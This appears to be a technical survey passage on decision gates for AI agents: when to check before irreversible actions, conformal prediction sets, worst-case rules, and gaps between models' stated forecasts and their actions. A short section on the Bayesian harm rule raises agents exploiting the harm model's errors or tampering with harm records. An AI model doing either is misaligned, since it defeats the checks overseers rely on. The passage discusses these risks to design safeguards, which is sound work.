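Oh and colleagues present this as a prototype and have not shown that it predicts failure better. A developer would need a second model to classify each action, and it is hard to estimate how much information a reply contains. Lower uncertainty doesn't always mean a better chance of success. If a customer asks for a seat on a particular flight and the database shows that the flight is full, the agent has learned something useful, but its forecast of success should fall. A forecast made at a checkpoint can take account of the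 reply and what it says. The kind of action the agent has just taken could still be a useful input.

### Where in a task a gate gains most

A warning is useful only if someone can still act on it. Lin and colleagues point out that the benefit of stepping in can change during a task even if the chance of failure stays the same.

Suppose an agent reads an invoice, looks up the supplier's bank details, makes the payment and files a report. It has a 5% chance of finding the wrong details, and a payment to the wrong account costs 2,000. A check costs 10 and always reveals the mistake. Just before the payment, the check saves 100 on average, for a net gain of 90. Just after the payment, the chance of wrong details is still 5%, but if the bank can recover only one wrong payment in ten, the check saves 10 on average, which just covers its cost.

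Checking at the start would not help either, because the agent has not yet looked up the details. Waiting gives the gate more evidence, but waiting too long lets the agent take an irreversible action. If a mistake is easy to fix until a particular action, the best time to check is usually just before that action.

Reversible mistakes can also ruin a task by using up time. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both agents reported about 85% confidence in the mistaken step. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps the agents spent undoing the damage. Harder games may partly explain the low success rates, since they cause both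 more errors and more failures.

A gate for an agent with a limited number of steps therefore needs early checkpoints as well as one before each irreversible action. It should not wait for the agent's own forecast to drop, because these forecasts were most overconfident near the end. Compute also limits how often a gate can make a careful forecast. Sampling five forecasts at every step of a 50-step task takes 250 model calls. If the task has two irreversible actions, sampling five forecasts before each of them and at three earlier checkpoints takes 25 calls.

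## Guarding the decision against a wrong forecast

A gate that calculates expected values treats its forecast as correct. In the customer clean-up, a 0.5% chance of permanent loss gives an expected value of -461.5 whether the 0.5% comes from 10,000 logged clean-ups or from a language model's guess. A distribution must assign a definite probability to every outcome, even when there is no evidence for that probability. Ordinary recalibration corrects errors that show up in a log, but can't correct the probability of an outcome the log doesn't contain.

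Some methods make a weaker forecast than a single distribution by giving the gate a set of possible answers or several distributions. The gate then guards against the worst of them. This extra caution blocks some useful actions and makes the agent ask more questions, so it is worthwhile only if the protection outweighs those losses.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns almost any confidence score into a prediction set that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version. The developer collects $n$ held-out cases, which played no part in training the model and whose right answers the developer knows. Each case gets a score that is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability, such as one minus that probability. To include the right answer at a rate of $1-\alpha$,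 the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than that one.

Suppose an office agent must choose who receives an email, and the developer has nine past emails. The agent gave the right recipients probabilities of 97%, 95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 15%. For a rate of 80%, the developer takes the eighth-lowest score, which is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The set for a new email therefore contains every recipient to whom the agent gives a probability of at least 40%.

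| Sam in finance | Sam at the client firm | Someone else | Prediction set | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 5% | Sam in finance | Sends the email |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | Both Sams | Asks which Sam |
| 38% | 35% | 27% | Empty | Asks who should receive it |

If the new email is of the same kind as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It will be among the eight lowest 80% of the time, and in those cases the set will contain the right recipient. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are not calibrated, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how likely the data are.

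A set that must be right more often needs more cases. With fewer than 999 cases, a set that must be right 99.9% of the time has to contain every possible answer. The break-even chance of permanent loss in the customer clean-up is one in 2,700, and the minimum for an error rate that low is 2,699 cases.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one example, a user tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a prediction set from the five options. If the set holds a single option, the robot carries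 it out. Otherwise, it shows the set to a person, who chooses. If the person always answers correctly, the robot picks a wrong step only when the right one is missing from the set.

In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, the target was to choose the right plan 85% of the time. The robot did so 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their raw probabilities reached a chosen total, needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. Without help, the robot chose correctly 62% of the time. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 without the physical robot. Its forecasts were poorer because it favoured some option letters over others, but it still reached 87% by asking for help more often, in 86% of trials.

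The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution, and the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks. The guarantee also limits the error rate across all tasks, including those where the robot gets help. If the robot may choose wrongly in 15% of all tasks and acts without help in 33%, up to 45% of its unaided choices could be wrong without violating the guarantee. A developer who wants to limit mistakes in unaided actions has to measure those actions separately.

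### Where the average guarantee fails

As with calibration, an average rate can hide a much lower rate on the cases that matter most. If a gate's sets contain the right recipient for 931 of 950 ordinary emails but only 19 of 50 confidential ones, the overall rate is still 95%.

Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal sets as personalised measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee the rate for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. A developer can guarantee it for groups chosen in advance, such as emails with attachments, but this takes more data.

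The guarantee also no longer holds if new cases differ from the held-out ones. Some methods adjust the threshold after recent misses, but when the threshold controls irreversible actions, the adjustment comes after the harm is done.

Long tasks break exchangeability even when the tasks stay the same. An agent's situation at each step depends on its earlier actions, and a wrong action can lead to situations absent from the held-out data. Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one case. For each held-out task, they record the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, and they calibrate on these values. The robot then uses the resulting threshold at every step of a new task. If the right option's lowest probability in the new task meets the threshold, every step's set contains the right option. The held-out tasks include only correct actions, which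 is enough because a new task stays comparable to them until the first mistake.

The threshold has to be low enough for the weakest step of a task, so the robot often asks for help. In a test with a target of 75%, a robot arm sorting three toy foods chose correctly at every step in 76% of trials. It completed the task in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

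### Limiting the average loss

A prediction set treats every miss alike, whether it delays an email or leaks a file. Conformal risk control limits an average loss instead. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, credit it to Angelopoulos and others in 2022. It applies to losses that can only fall as the rule becomes more cautious. If $B$ is the largest possible loss and $L_i$ is the loss on held-out case $i$, the developer picks the least cautious threshold for which

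$$\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_n + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is now the highest average loss that the developer will accept. The extra $B$ means that the developer assumes the next case will be as bad as possible.

This assumption makes low loss limits hard to certify when disasters are rare and severe. If the largest loss $B$ is 100,000 and there are 999 held-out cases, $B$ alone adds 100 to the average. The method then can't certify an average loss below 100 per action, even if none of the 999 cases had any loss. Certifying a limit of 10 would take at least 9,999 cases.

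### Deferral thresholds for small agents

An agent on a phone or a robot may have to run on a small model and send hard decisions to a larger one in the cloud. ReDAct sets its deferral threshold to produce a chosen number of calls to the larger model, but this doesn't guarantee anything about success. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, July 2026) proposes a way to choose thresholds that does provide a guarantee about success. Its agent uses two thresholds. One ends the model's reasoning when a probe of its internal state indicates that the intended action has settled. The other, like ReDAct's, defers actions whose wording is too improbable.

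They choose both thresholds with a form of risk control called Learn-Then-Test:

1. The developer lists candidate pairs of thresholds.
2. For each pair, the agent runs complete held-out tasks.
3. A statistical test checks whether the pair meets a minimum success rate and a maximum share of deferred steps. The test gets stricter as the list gets longer, because one of many pairs could pass by luck.
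4. Among the pairs that pass, the developer picks the one that uses the least reasoning.

If future tasks come from the same source as the held-out ones, the chosen pair has at least a 90% chance of meeting both limits. Steps within a task can depend on each other in any way, because the procedure counts each complete task once.

The test is strict enough to reject pairs that score above the required minimum. In a programming benchmark with 45 pairs and 154 held-out problems, the minimum success rate was 69%, but a pair had to solve roughly 80% of the held-out problems to pass. The resulting agent met both limits on average and used 64% fewer reasoning tokens than one that calibrated only its deferral threshold. The reduction ranged from 43% to 65% across programming, questions that need several documents, and simulated household tasks. Farzaneh and Simeone suggest that shorter reasoning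 also improves deferral, because long reasoning can make the small model confident in a wrong action, so the steps where it needs help are harder to detect.

The guarantee is only as useful as the limits a developer can certify. For questions that need several documents, the minimum success rate was just 22%. If no pair passes the test, the agent uses full reasoning and never defers, which keeps cloud calls within their limit but does not guarantee the minimum success rate. A gate over risky actions should instead refer every action or stop.

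### Sets or probabilities

Simeone proves that an agent maximising value-at-risk can work from a prediction set when the guarantee applies to each individual case. Kiyani and colleagues prove a similar result for guarantees that hold on average, the kind that conformal prediction provides. Their decision-maker wants the highest payoff it can guarantee with a given probability, such as 95%. If the set is well designed, the decision-maker's best rule is again to choose the action whose worst payoff within the set is highest.

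The algorithm builds the sets from a model's probabilities and the payoffs, then calibrates them on held-out cases. If the probabilities are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the guaranteed payoff is lower. This is a strong argument for using sets when a developer has little reason to trust an agent's forecasts.

The goal itself can be wrong for a gate. In the two database clean-ups, a set that needs to be right only 95% of the time can contain just "success", so the agent promises a payoff of 50 and cleans both tables. At any higher rate, the set must include a failure, which makes the worst payoff from acting -200 or lower, so the agent leaves both tables alone. The agent never cleans the logs and spares the customer records at any rate, although the expected value of cleaning is +37.5 for the logs and -461.5 for the customer records.

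Averaging over cases adds another risk. The algorithm uses its permitted misses on the cases where caution would give up the largest predicted gains, no matter how severe a miss would be in those cases.

Hullman and colleagues question whether a coverage rate is connected to what a user wants. In their example, a doctor assesses a photograph of a rash, and the prediction set contains three conditions, one of them a rare cancer. The set doesn't show which condition is most likely. The doctor could use it to check a first impression, narrow the search, treat the three as equally likely or prepare for the worst. These strategies can lead to different treatments, and the coverage rate gives no reason to prefer one. A rational doctor with calibrated probabilities and no other information has a single best strategy, choosing the action with the best expected result.

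A doctor who has examined the patient may have information that the model lacks, and acting on the model's calibrated probability can then be worse than acting on the doctor's own judgement. Automated gates rarely have such extra information, so the case for using calibrated probabilities is stronger for them than for doctors.

Prediction sets work best when the agent is going to ask someone. The robot's set lists the possible options, and a person uses knowledge the robot lacks to choose between them. When nobody can answer and the gate must weigh a likely gain against a rare disaster, it needs an estimate of the disaster's probability.

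### Planning for several plausible distributions

A gate can use several probability distributions instead of relying on one. Simeone points out that, with a large log, the true average payoff of an action is lower than its logged average about half the time, so a gate that relies on the logged average will often overestimate the payoff. Simeone's gate instead uses a credal set, a collection of distributions close to the logged frequencies. It calculates each action's expected value under every distribution in the set, takes the lowest, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. If the set contains the true distribution with 95% probability, the true average payoff will be at least this value with the same probability.

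One way to build the set is to let a limited amount of probability move from some outcomes to others. With $m$ possible outcomes, $n$ logged actions and a permitted chance of error $\delta$, it is enough to allow a shift of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{m \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose that, after improving its safeguards, the first company logs 30,000 customer clean-ups, of which 95% succeed, 5% cause a recoverable error and none causes a permanent loss. The logged average is then +37.5. With three outcomes and a 5% chance of error, $r$ is about 0.92 percentage points. The worst distribution moves that much probability from success to permanent loss, which cuts the expected value to about -883, so the gate blocks the clean-up. The gate would allow a clean-up only after about 18 million had been logged without a permanent loss.

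The same log supports a much less cautious conclusion. By the rule of three, the rate of permanent loss is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the gate uses this upper limit for permanent loss and the logged frequencies for the other outcomes, the expected value is about +27.5, so the clean-up can go ahead. The first method is more cautious because it allows the same error in every probability, however rare the outcome. Setting a limit directly on the probability of each severe outcome makes better use of the data.

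Conditional value-at-risk is also a worst-case rule of this kind. Simeone shows that the average over the worst 1% of cases equals the lowest expected value among all distributions that give no outcome more than 100 times its forecast probability. In the original customer clean-up, the worst of these distributions raises the chance of permanent loss from 0.5% to 50% and puts the other 50% on recoverable errors, for an average of -50,100. A gate that uses this measure is protected against forecasts that understate a risk by a factor of up to 100, but not against forecasts that give a possible outcome zero probability.

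### Blocking an action on one plausible warning

Averaging over several explanations of the evidence can hide a danger that one of them predicts. Suppose an agent wants to shut down a server and has three theories about what the server does.

| Theory | Weight given the evidence | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 90% | 0.1% |
| A test program uses it | 9% | 1% |
| The monthly payroll runs on it | 1% | 60% |

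The average chance of harm is 0.78%, so a gate that blocks actions above 5% would allow the shutdown. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the average with the highest chance of harm among the sufficiently plausible theories. The rule ranks the theories by weight, heaviest first, and keeps a theory if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the payroll theory drops out because it has 1% of the combined weight. The highest remaining chance of harm is then 1%, so the gate allows the shutdown. If $\alpha$ is 0.5%, the payroll theory stays and the gate blocks the shutdown.

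They prove that if

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

where $P(\text{true theory})$ is the weight of the true theory before any evidence, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\text{kept theories}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

for every possible action at every point in time. The proof relies on the fact that evidence produced by the true theory seldom counts heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$, so a small enough $\alpha$ will almost always keep it. Unlike basic conformal prediction, this works when the agent's own actions affect what it observes next.

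The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, with positive weight. Without the payroll theory on the list, no value of $\alpha$ would have protected the payroll. The gate must also calculate the weights correctly and have a usable definition of harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested how much extra caution the guarantee requires, using a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown average rewards. Any reward above a limit caused an explosion that ended the run. The agent began with 1,024 equally weighted theories, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about one in 20,000. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the gate rejected almost everything, and the agent had few explosions but earned little, while with $\alpha$ close to one, the gate rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the gate performed much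 like one that averaged over the theories, and sometimes did worse on both explosions and reward. The experiment shows that the rule can be made very safe, but not that it makes better trade-offs than a simple average.

The problem is likely to be worse for agents in the real world. They need many more theories, so the true one starts with a smaller weight and $\alpha$ has to be smaller still. Developers would probably have to estimate the weights with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. To limit the excess caution, they suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

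They also describe a possible advantage when an agent could tamper with the records of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make the same predictions until the records fail, so data collected before then can't rule out either. A rule that keeps both could block the first attempt at tampering, if tampering counts as harmful under the theory about real harm.

### Noisier data and false confidence

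Poor data can also make a gate less cautious. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes this problem in satellite collision warnings. Analysts estimate the paths of two satellites from tracking data and calculate the probability that they will collide. If the best estimate is a near miss, a little uncertainty raises this probability because a collision becomes possible. More uncertainty eventually lowers it, because the forecast spreads over a huge region of space and only a tiny part of that region corresponds to a collision.

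Let $R$ be the combined radius of the two satellites and $S$ the uncertainty in the distance between them, assumed equal in both relevant directions. Even when the best estimate is a direct hit, the calculated probability of a collision is only

$$1 - e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}$$

The table shows the effect on a threshold of 0.044%, above which a NASA team treated an encounter as high risk.

| Uncertainty relative to satellite size ($S/R$) | Highest possible calculated probability | Chance of flagging a real head-on collision |
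|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 64.8% |
| Above 33.74 | Below 0.044% | 0% |

For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, this threshold cannot flag a collision until the uncertainty falls below about 170 metres. Uncertainties of hundreds of metres are common, and forecasts made more than a week ahead can be uncertain by kilometres.

Balch and colleagues prove that the problem is general. When someone infers an unknown quantity from data and describes it with an ordinary continuous distribution, there is always some false statement that will almost certainly receive a high probability. They prove this by drawing a tiny region around the true value. "The value is outside this region" is false, but it receives nearly all the probability because the region is so small. Many such statements don't matter in practice, but "the satellites will miss each other" does,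 and they say that analysts have to check case by case for others that matter.

Balch and colleagues' remedy is to draw a region around each satellite that contains its true position with, say, 99.9% confidence, and to treat the encounter as dangerous if the regions overlap. Noisier data then enlarge the regions and produce more warnings. If operators move a satellite whenever the regions overlap, at most about 0.23% of encounters will end in a collision. When there is time, the researchers recommend gathering more data before deciding.

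Commenters on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* defend the ordinary calculation. They argue that most pairs of satellites never collide, so someone who knows almost nothing about a pair should think a collision unlikely. Adding noise removes evidence that could have revealed the danger, without making anyone safer. One commenter adds that if tracking is accurate only to 100 metres, most manoeuvres to avoid a collision will be unnecessary. Another replies that a 99.9% chance of safety can come from a precise measurement of a miss or from a vague measurement that points to a collision, and that only the precise measurement is reassuring.

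An agent can face the same situation. Suppose it is about to wipe one of a company's 1,000 disks, and one disk, equally likely to be any of them, holds the only copy of the customer records. A scan flags the agent's chosen disk as the critical one. If such scans flag the right disk 90% of the time and otherwise flag another at random, the wipe has a 90% chance of destroying the records. If the scans are right only 2% of the time, the chance is 2%, and a gate that blocks actions with a risk above 5% lets the agent continue. This gate would let through one disastrous wipe per 10,000 proposals with the better scan, but one per 1,000 with the poorer scan, because it would never block anything.

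Both probabilities are calibrated, so the Bayesian calculation correctly reflects the evidence. The poorer scan discriminates less well. The fault lies in a gate that compares the probability with a fixed threshold and leaves out the option of looking again.

Using the value of information corrects this, because the agent then checks more when its data are worse. Suppose wiping an ordinary disk is worth 150, destroying the records costs 100,000 and a reliable check costs 20. Without any scan, the chance of disaster is 0.1%, so a check prevents an average loss of 100 and the agent should make it. If the 90% scan has named a different disk, the chance is about 0.01%, so a check would prevent an average loss of only 10 and the agent should go ahead without it.

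The Bayesian reply therefore succeeds if the starting probabilities are sound and the gate can measure again. In the example, the starting probabilities come from a real count of disks. If one in 100 user requests were actually aimed at the critical disk, wiping without a check would lose about 850 on average, while the gate would have calculated an average gain of about 50. The forum post similarly warns that people who know little about a subject may choose 10% as a modest guess when the true frequency could be one in 10,000.

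If no further measurement is possible, the Bayesian gate falls back on the base rate, which is right on average but can't identify the dangerous cases. A developer can check for this weakness in advance by calculating the highest probability of harm that the available evidence could produce. If that probability is below the gate's threshold, the gate will approve every action, including the disastrous ones, until it gets better evidence.

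## Making the action follow from the forecast

A gate with a good forecast can still produce a bad decision, because a model does not always act on the probability it outputs. Suppose an agent gives a log clean-up a 70% chance of success, but the threshold for that clean-up is 80%. The agent should leave the logs alone. It could err by cleaning them anyway, or by raising its forecast to 85% after reading how much a successful clean-up is worth, even though the payoff does not affect the chance of success.

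### Small models that contradict their own forecasts

Yamin and colleagues measured both errors in six small language models, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from the Qwen3.5 family. They made short written cases from ten records in each of 20 public datasets, which covered subjects from loan defaults to machine failures. Each model first estimated the probability of the event five times from the case alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. In a fresh conversation, the model then read the same case with a decision attached and gave a probability and an action together.

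Only the costs and the wording of the decision varied. The researchers used five pairs of costs, with thresholds from 9.1% to 90.9%, and eight wordings. One wording presented the choice as buying insurance, another as placing a bet, and another as taking either a flat fee or a larger one that depended on the event. With two attempts at each combination, this gave 16,000 decisions per model for each style of prompt.

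When the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of every model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same reply. Larger models were barely better. Stating the costs also shifted the probabilities by an average of 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between replies. A shift that large could take a 95% forecast below the 80% threshold for the log clean-up.

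Step-by-step reasoning fixed most of the contradictions in three of the larger models, which then erred in 5% to 8% of decisions. The smaller models still erred in 15% to 50%, even with a worked example in the prompt. Reasoning did less to stabilize the probabilities, which still moved by 10 to 27 points.

### Training a model to apply the costs

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models further on examples of good decisions. Each example's target was the model's own earlier probability, followed by the action that this probability and the stated costs imply. The targets did not depend on the real outcome, so the training could make a model's actions more consistent with its forecasts but could not improve the forecasts.

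Some models learned to give only the final answer, and others learned to write out the calculation first. Answer-only training reduced contradictions for every model, including on five subjects left out of training, and cut the movement in the probabilities to between 2 and 12 points. Training with the calculation worked even better on familiar wordings, where three models contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time.

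New wordings were harder. When the researchers held back a whole type of decision from training, such as both wordings about bets and contracts, the answer-only models still erred in 16% to 43% of those decisions. Three of the models trained to calculate did worse on such wordings than they had before training, when they were only prompted to reason. This suggests that much of the difficulty is recognising which numbers in a description are the costs, since the comparison that follows is simple.

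In the test with missing costs, half of the cases gave both costs, and the rest left out one or both. A fully correct response had to identify any missing cost and choose the right action when both costs were given.

| System | Correct about which costs are missing | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, answer only | 11% to 43% | 30% at most |
| One trained model, answer only | 85% to 99.7% | 78% to 94% |
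| Two trained models | 85% to 99.7% | 88% to 99% for five of the six |

The single trained model became good at detecting missing costs but still chose wrongly in 12% to 27% of the complete cases. In the two-model system, the first model checks for missing costs and passes complete cases to a second, trained only to calculate and decide. The second model chose wrongly in 2% to 18% of the cases it received. For the smallest Gemma model, the pair did slightly worse than the single model.

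These figures measure consistency, so a model could score perfectly while stating poor probabilities. The decisions were also simple, with only two options and two costs, but that simplicity makes the errors striking. A company that runs a small model on its own machines should expect them.

### What larger models do

Larger models make the same errors, though less often in the most recent tests. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models first gave probabilities for questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and then bet on the same questions at the market's odds. In a trial run with a fair coin, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly. On the real questions, no model followed its own forecast in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often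 than not. A reasonable adjustment towards the market's odds would not explain these reversals, because it would only make a bet smaller.

Pal and colleagues also offered the models a search tool that always returned the right answer. Models tended to search more when they were less confident, but the link was moderate for most models and absent for some combinations of model and confidence measure. When a user said an answer was wrong, models sometimes changed answers they had high confidence in and kept answers they had low confidence in.

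Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. Across the experiments, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, although seven models are too few to measure this precisely. A developer therefore has to test the agent's decisions as well as its forecasts.

Other studies found errors in both directions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering questions even when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, and lost far more than they would have by abstaining when their own stated confidence was too low. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports the opposite mistake, in which models ask for help even though doing so is certain to lower their score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence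 does affect what models do, which is compatible with these results if the effect is real but unreliable.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works without knowing how a model weighs one kind of error against another. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If the 30% reflected all the information the model used, the disease would be equally common in both groups. If it is more common in the diagnosed group, the diagnosis reflects information that the stated probability left out.

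The researchers ran this test on GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout with four diagnosis tasks and found such extra information for every combination of model and task. The amount was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated probability cut the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the extra information.

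### Costs that nobody stated

Even when a prompt doesn't specify how bad each kind of error is, a model's decisions imply a weighting, as does a threshold chosen without considering the consequences of errors. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) works out how heavily models weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary hospital visits when they give medical advice. It examines GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three smaller models, each at three levels of reasoning.

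The study followed a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, which had recognised only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues found that all the models they examined ranked patients by risk very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. But the weight the models implicitly gave to missed emergencies relative to unnecessary hospital visits differed widely, and it changed with the level of reasoning. A developer who doesn't specify this weight in the prompt is therefore accepting one that nobody chose.

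The researchers then stated the costs in plain language, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. The DeepSeek models did so with reasoning but barely responded without it, as did GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. When told that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50% more emergencies than ChatGPT Health, with no increase in unnecessary visits. OpenAI had reportedly built ChatGPT Health on GPT-5-mini, but the researchers could not reproduce the service's exact configuration.

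The gap between forecast and action is much narrower for frontier models than for small ones, and stating the costs narrows it further. The weak response to extreme cost ratios matters most for a gate. For the first company, a permanent loss is 2,000 times as large as the gain from a successful clean-up, a ratio far beyond any in the test.

### Deciding in words

Reasoning seems to help because it brings a model's action into line with what it already represents, and not because it sharpens the forecast. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as it moved through a maze to fetch a key and unlock a door. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and the value it placed on each position from its choices. They then split the loss from each move into two parts:

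$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss from not taking the best action given the belief} + \text{loss from not knowing the true state}$$

After the model reasoned, the first part fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The second rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the estimated beliefs became vaguer. In three failures the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The sizes of the two parts are uncertain because, before reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

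When a model decides by reasoning in words, other text can also influence the decision. Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from one decision into another, and the model's move followed the inserted text. *Nudgeability* (2026) added a confident or a doubtful phrase to a model's partly written reasoning. Doubtful phrases made models hand more problems to a tool. For some models, the choice differed between the two phrases on 53% to 70% of problems, but these were hardly more likely to be problems the model could not solve alone. An agent that reads emails and web pages will encounter many such phrases written by other people.

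### Calculating the decision outside the model

The alternative is to have the model supply probabilities and let ordinary software account for the stakes. Software that compares a probability with a threshold always acts in line with that probability. A developer can also ask for the forecast before giving the model the stakes, so they cannot shift it. If the stakes change, the developer can edit a number instead of hoping that a new prompt works.

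Yamin, Kelly and colleagues describe a simple version for hospitals. Clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and say how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit. The software then finds the threshold on the model's stated probabilities that would have minimized the weighted total of these two errors in those cases. This works even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, as most were in the study, provided that the model ranks patients well and its errors stay stable.

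Calculating the action outside the model has two drawbacks. Someone has to specify numerically how bad each outcome would be, but users tend to describe their priorities in words, if at all. The software also loses any information that the model's own choice would have revealed.

Suppose an agent gives each of 100 log clean-ups an 85% chance of success, and 85 succeed. It recommends 60 of them, of which 57 succeed, and advises against the other 40, of which 28 succeed. Software that uses only the 85% figure would run all 100, for a net gain of 1,250. If it ran only the 60 recommended clean-ups, the gain would be 2,250. The remedy is to treat the recommendation as evidence. With enough past cases, the software can estimate a 95% chance of success for recommended clean-ups and 70% for the others, and then apply the costs to those figures.

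Developers who leave the decision to the model can still check its actions against its forecasts. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Singh and others that measures how far an agent's actions diverge from its stated beliefs during a long task. A widening gap serves as a warning. They also cite a finding that the software around the model can cause such a gap, so developers should run the check on the complete agent.

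### A controller that updates its belief

*Agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) argues for a more ambitious version, in which the controller is a separate program that keeps a probability for each possible state of the task. The controller treats each report from a model or tool as evidence, updates its probabilities, and calls another tool only if the expected benefit exceeds the price.

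They put the probabilities in the controller partly because a language model's own probabilities concern its wording, not the outcome of the task. Researchers have also found that language models do not reliably revise their predictions as probability theory requires. The controller avoids this problem by working with a few quantities that matter for the decision, and a developer can check its forecasts of those quantities against real outcomes.

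In one of their examples, several agents write and review a piece of code, and the controller tracks the chance that it will pass all its tests. Let $y$ be the outcome, pass or fail, and let $p_0(y)$ be its probability at the start. When agent $i$ sends a message $z$, the controller looks up $q_i(y \mid z)$, the share of past tasks with such a message that ended in $y$. It then changes its belief from $r_{\text{old}}$ to

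$$r_{\text{new}}(y) \propto r_{\text{old}}(y)\left(\frac{q_i(y \mid z)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha_i}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The exponent $\alpha_i$ is a reliability weight. At 1 the message counts in full, and at 0 it counts for nothing.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of such code passes overall, and 80% passes when a reviewing agent has approved it. The reviewer approves, and its weight is 1. For a pass, the controller multiplies 0.6 by 0.8/0.6 and gets 0.8, so its belief that the code will pass rises from 60% to 80%. For a fail, it multiplies 0.4 by 0.2/0.4 and gets 0.2.

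The controller now has to decide whether to run the tests. Delivering working code has a payoff of 100, delivering faulty code has a payoff of −300, and delivering nothing has a payoff of 0. Running the tests subtracts 15 from the payoff. Delivering the code untested gives an average payoff of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Testing first and delivering only code that passes gives an average of 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65, so the controller should run the tests.

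The same method works when the task has more than two possible states. In another of the paper's examples, a system has failed, and the cause may be a memory leak, a timing error or a change in an outside service. The controller keeps a probability for each cause, updates them as agents inspect logs and recent changes, and chooses the repair with the best average result. It needs a distribution over the causes because a repair that is harmless for one cause may do damage if the cause is another.

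### Evidence counted twice

The update assumes that each message brings independent evidence. Suppose the controller asks the same reviewer three times, in slightly different words, and gets three approvals. If the second and third only repeat the first, the chance of passing is still 80%. But the controller will raise its belief to 91% after the second approval and 97% after the third. At 97%, it expects the tests to prevent an average loss of only about 10, which is less than they cost, so it delivers the code untested and earns 20 on average instead of 65.

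Papamarkou and colleagues recognise this weakness. Agents often share a model, a prompt or a set of retrieved documents, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Lin and colleagues warn that agents' votes are no longer independent once the agents have talked to each other. A reliability weight of 1/3 would make three identical approvals count as one and bring the belief back to 80%. But with that weight, a single approval would raise the belief only to about 68%, so the right weight depends on how much the messages overlap.

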